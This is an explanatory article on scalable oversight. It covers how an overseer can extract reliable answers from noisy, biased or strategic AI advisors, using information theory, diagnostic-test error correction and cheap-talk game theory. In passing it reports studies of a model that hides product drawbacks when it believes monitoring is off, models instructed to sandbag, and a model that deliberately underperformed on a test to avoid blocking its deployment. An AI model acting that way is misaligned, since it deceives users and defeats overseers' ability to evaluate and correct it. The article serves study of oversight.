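# Getting reliable information from biased or adversarial AI advisors

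## What an unreliable advisor's answers are worth

People increasingly act on answers from AI models that know more about the subject than they do. Programmers merge code that a model wrote, and companies have one model grade another's work because no employee could read it all. These are cases of what AI safety research calls scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when the supervisor cannot reliably tell its good output from its bad. The *overseer* is the person, or the weaker but trusted model, that must decide what is true or what to do. The *advisor* is the AI model whose answers the overseer uses but cannot take on trust. A *label* is the correct answer to a question, which the overseer has from a source other than the advisor. This section deals with cases where the overseer has few labels or none, since an overseer who could look up every answer would not need an advisor.

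How much such an overseer can still learn depends less on how often the advisor errs than on the way it errs.

### Four kinds of advisor

A noisy advisor makes mistakes at random. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested several models on thousands of yes/no science forecasts. GPT-5.4 answered yes to 63.5% of the questions whose correct answer was yes and to 60.3% of those whose correct answer was no, so its answers hardly depended on the truth.

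A systematically biased advisor errs in the same direction however the overseer uses its answers. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that language models acting as graders recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists other grader biases, towards answers in a certain position, longer answers, and the grader's own writing.

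An anti-correlated advisor is right less often than chance. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the model Gemma 3 27B answered 99.0% of a set of factual questions correctly in an empty conversation and 11.8% of them in an "opposite day" conversation.

A strategic advisor chooses its answers for their effect on the overseer and adapts to how the overseer reads them. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, built one by instructing the model Kimi K2.6, in the role of a sales assistant, to care only about sales and to hide this from anyone who might be watching. A customer then asked about the drawbacks of a subscription. Even when a memo in the prompt said that monitoring was down, the model withheld the drawbacks in only 11% of runs. In the other runs, it usually cited oversight or a suspected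 trap in its reasoning. After the researchers finetuned it on documents that made the memo credible, it withheld the drawbacks in 90% of runs. This behavior depended heavily on the instructions. None of the 13 open-weight models that the team first tried without them reliably behaved this way.

Real advisors are usually both noisy and biased. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separated noise from bias in multiple-choice tests by reordering the options. The less accurate a model was, the more often its answer changed with the order (a rank correlation of −0.95), and the changes clustered on questions where two options were nearly tied. Bias towards one particular option was a separate quantity, and correcting for it mainly reduced that bias, with less effect on how often answers changed.

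### Accuracy and information

Take a yes/no question on which the overseer starts with even odds, and an advisor that is right with probability p whichever answer is true. Suppose the advisor answers yes. Bayes' rule gives the chance that yes is correct:

P(yes is correct | advisor answers yes) = (p × ½) / (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p

An overseer who knows an advisor's accuracy, p, can learn as much from an advisor with p = 0.1 as from one with p = 0.9. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the advisor says yes, the overseer can be 90% sure of yes when p is 0.9 and 90% sure of no when p is 0.1. The advisor to avoid is one with p = 0.5, whose answer leaves the odds unchanged.

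Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put numbers on this in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Imagine a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles 1% of them. It is tempting to credit the line with 990. But the same bookkeeping would credit a line of pure noise with 500, since half its digits come out right by luck, and the recipient could do as well by tossing a coin. Shannon's correction is to subtract the recipient's remaining uncertainty about the original message. For a yes/no question with even odds, each answer is then worth

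1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and one bit is enough to settle the question. The line with 1% errors delivers 919 bits a second. An advisor that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits per answer, and so does one that is right 10% of the time. At 70% or 30% the figure is 0.12, less than a quarter as much. At 50% it is zero.

Part of the loss comes from not knowing which answers are wrong. Shannon showed that H(p) is exactly the amount of extra information a helper would have to send to mark the errors. In practice, an advisor's tone does very little to mark them. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Hedging scored 0.56 as a way of sorting right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect sorting is 1.

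The formula also assumes that the advisor errs equally often on both kinds of question, which the graders that Jain and colleagues studied do not. If such a grader accepts 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones, and half the outputs are valid, an acceptance raises the chance that an output is valid from 50% to only 56%, while a rejection makes it 86% likely that the output is invalid. The grader is right about 60% of the time, and each verdict carries about 0.07 bits of information, roughly twice as much as one from an equally accurate advisor with the same error rate on both kinds of question. If 90% of the outputs are valid, the grader's accuracy rises to 89%, but accepting every output unread would be 90% accurate.

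A biased advisor can also seem anti-correlated with the truth. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed five models original and altered pictures of familiar subjects and asked a yes/no question about each, such as whether a puma shown with five legs was an animal with four legs. The models were right on every original picture but on only 25% of the altered ones, and they mostly answered yes to both kinds. An overseer who had seen only the altered pictures would start reversing the answers, and would then be wrong about every original.

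### True, False and Random

In 1996 the logician George Boolos published what he called the hardest logic puzzle ever. It depends on a random speaker's answers being useless, unlike a liar's. Three gods are named True, False and Random. True always tells the truth, False always lies, and Random does one or the other by chance. A visitor must work out which god is which by asking three yes/no questions, each put to one god. The gods answer "da" or "ja", and the visitor does not know which word means yes.

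The visitor can get the truth out of False without knowing that it is False. *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) wraps the question q inside another one: "If I asked you q, would you say 'ja'?" Suppose that "ja" means yes and that the true answer to q is yes. True would say "ja" to q and truthfully answers "ja". False would say "da" to q but lies about that too, so the two lies cancel and it also answers "ja". Both gods still answer "ja" if "ja" means no, so "ja" always indicates that the answer to q is yes.

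The visitor uses the first question to find a god who is not Random, asking god B, in the wrapped form, whether A is Random. If the reply is "ja", either A or B is Random, so C is not. If the reply is "da", A is not Random. The visitor can then identify all three gods by asking the one known not to be Random two more wrapped questions. *Boolos' "The Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever" and coinduction* (Fujita and Kurata, 2023) shows that, in a generalised version of the puzzle, the number of Randoms determines whether a solution exists.

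In Boolos's guidelines, a hidden coin decides whether Random speaks truly or falsely. Rabern and Rabern noticed that this makes him as useful as the other two gods, because during any one answer he is either a truth-teller or a liar, and a wrapped question about his current state of mind works on both. They amended the puzzle so that the coin picks the word itself, "da" or "ja", which makes his answer uninformative. *A logical treatment of noise* (2022) argues that Boolos seems to have meant this from the start. An advisor that wavers between honesty and lying may therefore still give usable information if it stays in one state while answering a question, but no phrasing helps when its output does not depend on the truth.

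Advisors like False are probably rare, because being reliably wrong takes knowledge. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows this idea from clinical tests for faked impairment. Someone who does not know the answers to a forced-choice test scores at chance, so a score far below chance suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. Cacioli told three small language models to underperform on ten-option questions. None scored significantly below the 10% chance rate in any of four subjects. Llama-3-8B, which complied most, shifted its answers towards options E and F. Only a more exact instruction, to pick the least likely answer, produced reliably wrong answers. Under that instruction, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 2.4% in economics, against 54.6% when it answered honestly.

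Ordinary bad reasoning behaves more like Llama's drift. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a page on the forum LessWrong, argues that faulty reasoning does not yield "antitrue" conclusions that can simply be negated. Models do sometimes score below chance without being prompted to, though the evidence is thin. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models match texts to their writers' ages, a task where guessing averages one correct match per session. DeepSeek V4 averaged 0.69, which the study treats as only suggestive.

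### More than two options

An advisor that is right 10% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time only when there are two options, because ruling out one then identifies the other. If there are four equally likely options and an advisor always picks a wrong one, choosing evenly among them, its answer still leaves three possibilities. That answer provides log₂ 4 − log₂ 3 = 0.42 bits, compared with 2 bits from an advisor that is always right. For K equally likely options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, an answer provides log₂ K − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(K − 1) bits, where p is the probability that the advisor is right and H(p) is the binary entropy of p.

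| How often the advisor is right | Bits per answer, yes/no | Bits per answer, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.37 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

On economics questions, Qwen scored 54.6% when it answered honestly and 2.4% when it inverted its answers. By the same formula, each honest answer gave the reader about 0.89 bits and each inverted answer about 0.06. Qwen had to use its knowledge to score as low as 2.4%, but almost none of that knowledge reached the reader.

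In machine learning, a complementary label names a class to which an item does *not* belong (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017, *Learning from Complementary Labels*). *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) collects such labels from human specialists, since a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. For a question with K options, it takes K − 1 different complementary labels to equal one ordinary label. With four options, an answer that avoids the excluded one can still be wrong two times in three. If a model is right half the time on four-option questions, an overseer needs five times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones to measure its accuracy with the same precision.

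A question answered in free text has many possible answers, so ruling one out gives little information. If a thousand answers were equally plausible, ruling out one would give about 0.0014 bits. If a model reliably names the wrong cause of a software crash, its user learns almost nothing about the right one.

However, wrong answers lose information only to the extent that they are unpredictable. An advisor that always names the option *after* the correct one is never right, but it still delivers the full 2 bits because the overseer can step back a letter. Shannon called a fixed alteration like this distortion, and noted that the receiver can undo it as long as no two messages come out the same. An advisor is *invertible* if a fixed rule turns its answers back into the truth. Sometimes the overseer can recover the truth by asking smaller questions. A liar that inverts every yes/no answer reveals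 a four-option answer in two questions, starting with "Is it A or B?" *Two Agents, One Prompt, and Your Weight* (2025) uses a similar reduction on a truth-teller-and-liar puzzle whose answers are not yes or no, and it also requires the speakers to behave consistently.

### What the overseer has to find out

All these calculations assumed that the overseer knows the advisor's accuracy. Suppose the overseer knows only that the advisor is right either 90% or 10% of the time, and has no idea which. The advisor's answer is then as likely to be wrong as right, so it is worthless. If the advisor gets one labelled question right, the overseer can be 90% sure of having the better advisor, and can expect its next answer to be right 82% of the time. So the overseer has to learn the advisor's error pattern, meaning which wrong answers go with which truths, and estimating that from a handful of labels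 requires its own methods.

The pattern must then hold on unlabelled questions, where it can fail in ways that are hard to predict. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) paired well-known riddles with altered twins and found that the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the twin. Several models in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave the textbook answer, "switch", to a version of the Monty Hall game-show problem in which the contestant should stay. An overseer who had checked them on the textbook version would have trusted them. The overseer's wording can also change the pattern. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), graders stayed at 96% to 97% accuracy under three prompts, while their leniency score fell from 81.3% under the most basic prompt to 52.4% under the longest.

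Finally, the overseer has to find out whether the advisor changes its answers depending on how they will be checked or used. One test environment in *The Point of No Return* (2026) puts an AI investment advisor on commission. Each month it recommends a product whose expected returns and audit risk it can see but the investor cannot. The investor either follows the recommendation or audits it, and the advisor earns nothing if audited. The advisor therefore has a motive to be honest when an audit looks likely, which makes its record in audited months a poor guide to its honesty in other months. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes a model that learned from its instructions that a score above 50% on a test would block its deployment. The model did worse on the test and wrote in its reasoning that it had to. Reversing an advisor's answers works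 indefinitely if it always lies, but a strategic advisor that notices the reversal can make every reversed answer wrong by telling the truth.

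## Measuring an advisor's errors and correcting for them

If an overseer has labels for some questions, and the advisor errs in the same way on the rest, the overseer can treat the advisor like a medical test with known error rates. The overseer measures the advisor's errors on the labelled questions and corrects for them on the others. Epidemiologists worked out the arithmetic decades ago, and researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' work, usually called "LLM judges".

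### The error table

Suppose an advisor answers 100 labelled yes/no questions, half of which have yes as the correct answer, with these results:

| | Advisor answers yes | Advisor answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is yes (50 questions) | 10 | 40 |
| Correct answer is no (50 questions) | 45 | 5 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true yeses to which the advisor answers yes, here 10/50 = 0.2. *Specificity* is the share of true noes to which it answers no, here 5/50 = 0.1. Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, combines them:

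J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect advisor has J = 1. If an advisor answers yes equally often whatever the truth is, it has J = 0 and its answers are useless. Examples are a coin flip and an advisor that always answers yes. A negative J means that the advisor answers yes more often when the correct answer is no than when it is yes, so the overseer should reverse its answers. The advisor in the table has J = −0.7. Reversing its answers gives a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.9 and a J of 0.7.

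Accuracy is a poor guide to whether reversal will help, because accuracy depends on the mix of questions. The lenient graders that Jain and colleagues studied had a sensitivity of about 0.96 and a specificity of about 0.25, so J was about 0.21. If only 10% of the outputs are valid, a grader like that is right 32% of the time, and reversing its verdicts would raise accuracy to 68%. But the overseer would then accept only the outputs that the grader had rejected, and fewer than 2% of those are valid.

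A weak or biased grader can still be worth keeping if the overseer has labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined the verdicts of several graders and used labels to correct the result. Keeping all the graders usually worked better than dropping the least accurate ones, partly because a bias that labels can reveal still carries information.

### Correcting a rate

Overseers often want a proportion, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct, more than a verdict on each item. The share of questions to which an advisor answers yes is made up of the true yeses it recognises and the true noes it gets wrong:

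observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

Suppose the advisor in the table answers 1,000 new questions and says yes to 620. The corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.1 − 1) / (−0.7) = 0.40. As a check, the advisor would say yes to 80 of 400 true yeses and 540 of 600 true noes, which makes 620. The correction works even though J is negative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the statistical properties of the estimate, and its only requirement for the grader is that J is not zero.

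The correction recovers the proportion of questions whose correct answer is yes, but it doesn't identify which 400 they are. To judge a single answer, the overseer needs Bayes' rule. In this batch, the chance that the correct answer is yes is 13% when the advisor answers yes and 84% when it answers no.

Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. At J = 0.05 the error grows twentyfold. An overseer who put 2,500 questions to such an advisor would know the observed rate to within about 2 percentage points, but the corrected rate only to within about 40. That is before counting the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, which the overseer has to estimate from labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the full variance:

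[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate among n unlabelled questions, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ and q₀ are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled yeses and noes. More answers from the advisor shrink only the first term. In the worked example, the corrected rate of 40% has a margin of about 10 points either way, and five sixths of the variance comes from the 100 labels. The overseer would have got a slightly more precise estimate by labelling 100 of the new questions at random and ignoring the advisor. The table becomes worth the labelling effort when the overseer can reuse it on the next batch.

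### Results with language models as graders

Lee and colleagues first simulated a grader with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. Over 10,000 runs, a 95% confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

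They then tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini graded the same pairs, and they used a random tenth of the human votes as labels. Over 100 such splits, the correction reduced the average bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they examined. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of cases, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

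The team also asked when a corrected grader beats using the same labels directly on the test questions. Even with unlimited verdicts, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right at least 85% of the time (J of about 0.71). None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

When J is high, the correction matters most for rare things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity. At those rates, the formula lowers an observed overlap of 5% to 2%, because most of the apparent matches are false positives, but barely changes an overlap of 20%. The study's conclusions were the same with or without the correction.

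A corrected estimate can be badly wrong if there are too few labels of one kind, even if there are plenty of the other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether recommended titles came from the catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the researchers had only three labelled examples of titles outside it, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. People also entered their labels on a form that displayed the grader's verdict, which biases the labels towards that verdict and makes the grader look more accurate than it is.

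### How many labels reversal needs

Reversing a good advisor's answers does more damage than ignoring them, so the overseer needs solid evidence that J is negative before reversing any. On a test of 20 labelled questions, half with yes as the answer, J is negative exactly when accuracy is below 50%. An advisor that guesses will get five or fewer right with probability 0.021, so a score that low is fairly strong evidence against a single advisor chosen in advance.

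A low score is weak evidence that an advisor is reliably wrong if it was picked as the worst of many. Among 100 advisors who are only guessing, about two will get five or fewer questions right out of 20, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Reversing such an advisor's answers appears to make it right at least 75% of the time, but on new questions it will still be right only about half the time. An overseer who screens many advisors, or many prompts for the same advisor, should therefore retest the low scorers on fresh labels. A guessing advisor has only a 2% chance of scoring that low again. Requiring two or fewer right answers on the first test would also remove nearly all the flukes, but it would miss about a third of the advisors that are right only 10% of the time.

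The number of labels the overseer needs depends on how consistently wrong the advisor is. The values in the last column below keep the chance of a false alarm at about 2%.

| True accuracy | Chance of five or fewer right out of 20 | Labels for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | about 12 |
| 30% | 42% | about 50 |
| 45% | 6% | about 800 |

An advisor's average accuracy can also hide errors that the overseer could correct by reversing its answers. Suppose an advisor is right on 90% of chemistry questions and 10% of law questions. On an equal mixture it is right half the time, so it seems to be guessing. When the overseer measures the topics separately, J is 0.8 for chemistry and −0.8 for law, and reversing only the law answers makes the advisor 90% accurate on both.

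Real graders also vary by topic, though less dramatically. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J separately for each exam subject and each model whose answers the graders marked. The grader Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.67 on mathematics answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.18 on biology answers from Gemma 3 12B.

Separating topics leaves fewer labels for each one. Twenty labels split between two topics become ten per topic, and a guessing advisor gets at most one of ten right about 1% of the time. An overseer who keeps trying new ways to divide the questions will eventually find a topic on which a useless advisor looks reversible, so it is safer to fix the topics before seeing the results.

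### Below-chance scores as evidence of knowledge

Cacioli borrowed a method from clinical psychology called symptom validity testing, which treats a score far below chance as a sign of hidden knowledge.

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. The examiner showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set in every one of more than ten trials. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong only about 0.1% of the time, so he was almost certainly working out the right answer and then avoiding it.

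A score at chance on a forced choice test does not prove ignorance. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial proportion of people who feign impairment deliberately randomise their answers, and the test misses them. However, *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* notes that people who know the right answers may find it very difficult to guess at random.

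*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) applies a rule from neuropsychology to tests of AI agents. Under this rule, a score is evidence of an ability only after separate indicators have ruled out other ways of producing it. Checking for below-chance scores would not be enough on its own, because that check failed to detect the small models that Cacioli told to underperform.

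False alarms are also possible, because the argument depends on ignorant people guessing, and people with a misconception don't guess. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave 90 students 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students averaged 47%, but on one question only 19% chose the right answer, and they had no reason to hide what they knew. A test full of such questions would produce scores far below chance without any concealment. An overseer can reverse answers that come from a misconception just as well as deliberate lies, but only on questions that trigger the same misconception.

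### Whether people can use an advisor that is usually wrong

People tend to pass over advisors that are usually wrong when they have a choice. Naborn, André and colleagues (2023), in *Would You Use a South-Pointing Compass?*, offered 278 people a bonus for predicting the winner of a baseball game. Each chose to see the forecast of either a model that was right 50% of the time or one that was right 30% of the time. Betting against the second model would have won 70% of the time, but 78% of the participants chose the first. In another experiment, people imagined choosing or rejecting a film and decided whether to consult someone who shared their taste or someone who disagreed with it. The preference for the advisor who shared their taste was weaker when the task was to reject a film. The team suspects that people look for information that confirms an option and neglect information that rules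 one out.

Jones and colleagues tested how people respond to a bad advisor they can't replace. Participants discussed four questions with a language model that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. In some versions of the experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each question. On a fifth question, the model disagreed with the participant's initial answer. The table shows how often participants then adopted the model's answer.

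| Fifth question and form of advice | Feedback, model always right before | Feedback, model always wrong before | No feedback, always right before | No feedback, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, conversation | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct, conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Participant confident and correct, one-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

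Four wrong answers reduced participants' reliance on the model only when they received feedback, and even then unsure participants followed it 61% of the time. Those participants had noticed its record, rating it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and 5.6 out of 7 for how often it was wrong. The model had been instructed to mislead them, but they could not tell whether it was doing that or making mistakes. A bare hint with the same record persuaded far fewer people than the model did (6% compared with 21%), which suggests that the model's arguments were part of the reason people followed it.

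These figures measure misplaced trust better than they measure skill at reversing the model's advice. There were two options and the model always disagreed with the participant on the fifth question, so participants who distrusted the model and those who deliberately reversed its answer would both have kept their own. The model's last answer was also right half the time for unsure participants, so following it was not always a mistake. A cleaner test would have a known liar agree with participants and see whether they switch answers.

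Telling people about an advisor's faults helps only somewhat. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisors that differed in accuracy and confidence. They relied more on the better advisors but gave their own judgment too much weight, even when they were told each advisor's characteristics in one experiment. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that telling people how an AI behaves on particular kinds of case made them significantly more accurate at some tasks but not all. An overseer who has measured a negative J would probably do better to have a program reverse the answers before anyone reads them.

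### When the pattern drifts

All these corrections assume that the advisor errs on the unlabelled questions as it did on the labelled ones. The proportion of true yeses can differ between the two sets without biasing the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated labelled sets in which between 25% and 75% of the items were correct, while the share in the test set stayed at 50%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, and it still required sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets.

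Fiedler reports a case in which a grader's error rates differed between the models being compared. Two graders marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was actually more accurate by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it behind by 12.7 points. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, against 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models with a single error table widened this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The other grader, Gemma 4, put Gemma 3 behind by 22 points after the same correction.

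A separate table for each model removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ did better, using a method that starts from the labelled answers of the model under test and relies less on the grader as J falls towards zero. It put Gemma 3 ahead with both graders, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference between models could be zero before using a shared correction table. A shared table can still give a wrong result when the models pass this check. On mathematics, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind.

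Drift does the most harm when an overseer reverses the advisor's answers. Suppose the advisor from the error table meets a new kind of question on which it is reliable, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the true rate is again 40%. It now says yes to 38% of the questions, which is close to the true rate, but correcting that figure with the old table gives 74%. Reversing the answers reduces their accuracy from 86% to 14%. The overseer can't detect the change from the unlabelled answers alone, because the old table is compatible with any observed rate between 20% and 90%. A few fresh labels would provide a warning, because if the old table still held, the advisor would get three new questions in a row right less than 1% of the time.

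## Advisors that adapt to being corrected

A few fresh labels will usually expose an advisor whose errors have drifted by accident. An advisor that changes its answers because the overseer has begun to reverse them is harder to handle, since each correction gives it a reason to change again. Game theory and information theory give fairly exact conditions under which such an advisor can defeat any correction, and they show how much information still reaches the overseer when their goals partly align.

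### The hidden coin

A fair coin lies under a cup. The advisor has looked at it and the overseer has not. The advisor names the correct side with probability q. The overseer follows the answer with probability r and otherwise picks the opposite side. The overseer can be right by following a true answer or by reversing a false one, so

P(overseer is right) = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = ½ + ½(2q − 1)(2r − 1)

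If the advisor keeps telling the truth only 10% of the time (q = 0.1), the overseer should always reverse its answers (r = 0) and will be right 90% of the time. But an advisor that learns of the reversal can switch to always telling the truth (q = 1), and then the overseer is never right. Reversing only some of the answers reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. An overseer that reverses 80% of them is right only 20% of the time after the advisor switches.

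A hostile advisor can limit the overseer to being right half the time without knowing what the overseer is doing. If it sets q = ½, the second term of the formula is zero for every value of r. Keeping records won't help the overseer if each round brings a new toss, because the answers have no pattern to find. Any other policy with a Youden's index of zero, such as always calling heads, works just as well for the advisor.

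The overseer can protect itself by ignoring the advisor and guessing, which gives it a 50% chance of being right whatever q is. If it knew the coin was weighted to land heads 90% of the time, it could call heads and be right 90% of the time. So a hostile advisor can always withhold what it knows, but it can make the overseer do worse than it would alone only if the overseer acts on the advisor's answers.

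### Partly shared interests

Few advisors want the overseer to fail outright. A contractor would like the client to spend somewhat more than the job needs, but not to go bankrupt. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this situation. In the model, the advisor's messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that sending them does not itself affect the advisor's payoff and the overseer cannot check them.

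In the simplest version, the truth is a number ω that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The advisor sees ω and sends a message, and the overseer then picks an action a. Their payoffs are

overseer: −(a − ω)²

advisor: −(a − ω − b)²

The overseer wants to match the truth, and the advisor wants the overseer to overshoot it by b. Suppose a company is deciding how much to spend on security. The right amount could be anything up to $1 million, and the advisor wants the company to spend $80,000 too much, so b = 0.08.

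Plain honesty is not stable here. If the company took the advisor's figure at face value, the advisor would add $80,000. If the company learned to subtract $80,000, the advisor would add $160,000, and so on. Vagueness can be stable, though. In an *equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the advisor in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth, and the overseer acts on the midpoint of that interval. (The theorem is correct, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, had to repair its proof.)

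The advisor's temptation at the boundaries determines how wide the intervals are. If the truth lies exactly on the boundary t between two intervals, the advisor must be indifferent between reporting the lower one and reporting the upper one. Its preferred action, t + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length ℓ₁ and the upper one ℓ₂, the midpoints are t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2, and halfway between them is t + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives

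ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the lengths add up to 1 only if the shortest is

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

This has to be positive, which limits N. The largest number of intervals that any equilibrium allows is

N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For b = 0.08 the expression inside them is 2.05, so N = 3, and the lengths are 0.013, 0.333 and 0.653. The security advisor can credibly tell the company that the right budget is below $13,000, between $13,000 and $347,000, or above $347,000. The company then spends about $7,000, $180,000 or $673,000. If the right amount is $300,000, the advisor would like $380,000. That is closer to $180,000 than to $673,000, so the advisor has no reason to exaggerate.

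The intervals are wider at the top because the advisor is biased upwards, so its claims of a large need are the least credible. As b grows, the number of intervals falls, and once b reaches ¼ there is only one, so the messages carry no information. For any b, there is also an equilibrium in which the advisor's messages are unrelated to what it knows and the overseer ignores them.

Vague advice leaves both sides worse off than truthful advice would. At b = 0.08 the company's typical error (the root mean square) is about $162,000, compared with $289,000 without advice and zero if the advisor tells the truth. The advisor's average loss is 0.0327 in the equilibrium. It would be only b² = 0.0064 if the advisor could bind itself to tell the truth, because the company would then always miss the advisor's preferred figure by exactly $80,000. The advisor can't get this smaller loss because nobody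 would believe its promise to be truthful.

### Language models as advisors

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the advisor's position: four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and four non-reasoning models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). Each model received ω, b and the payoff rules, and sent one short message. The team collected 39,569 messages across five values of b, using the same 200 values of ω each time. A statistical decoder served as the overseer. It learned from logged messages how each model's wording related to the truth, then estimated ω from messages not used in training.

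The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. The last two columns give the share of the information about ω that the messages carried, where 1 is full revelation. The pooled figures leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias b | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
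| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the theory predicts. They mostly announced the true number plus their bias, ω + b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they sent were within 0.002 of ω + b. The decoder undid this by subtracting a constant, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Telling them to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made a negligible difference. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people playing this game in laboratories also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium allows.

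When the models were then given a hint, the number of intervals in the equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The other two reasoning models did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without reasoning almost never did. It is less clear whether the successful models worked out the intervals themselves. When the hint gave an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it in 9% to 35% of messages and named an interval from the true partition. GPT-5.5 almost never did this, and instead sent labels such as "Interval 9" that fitted the false hint. The formula for the boundaries is also standard enough that it was very likely in the models' training data.

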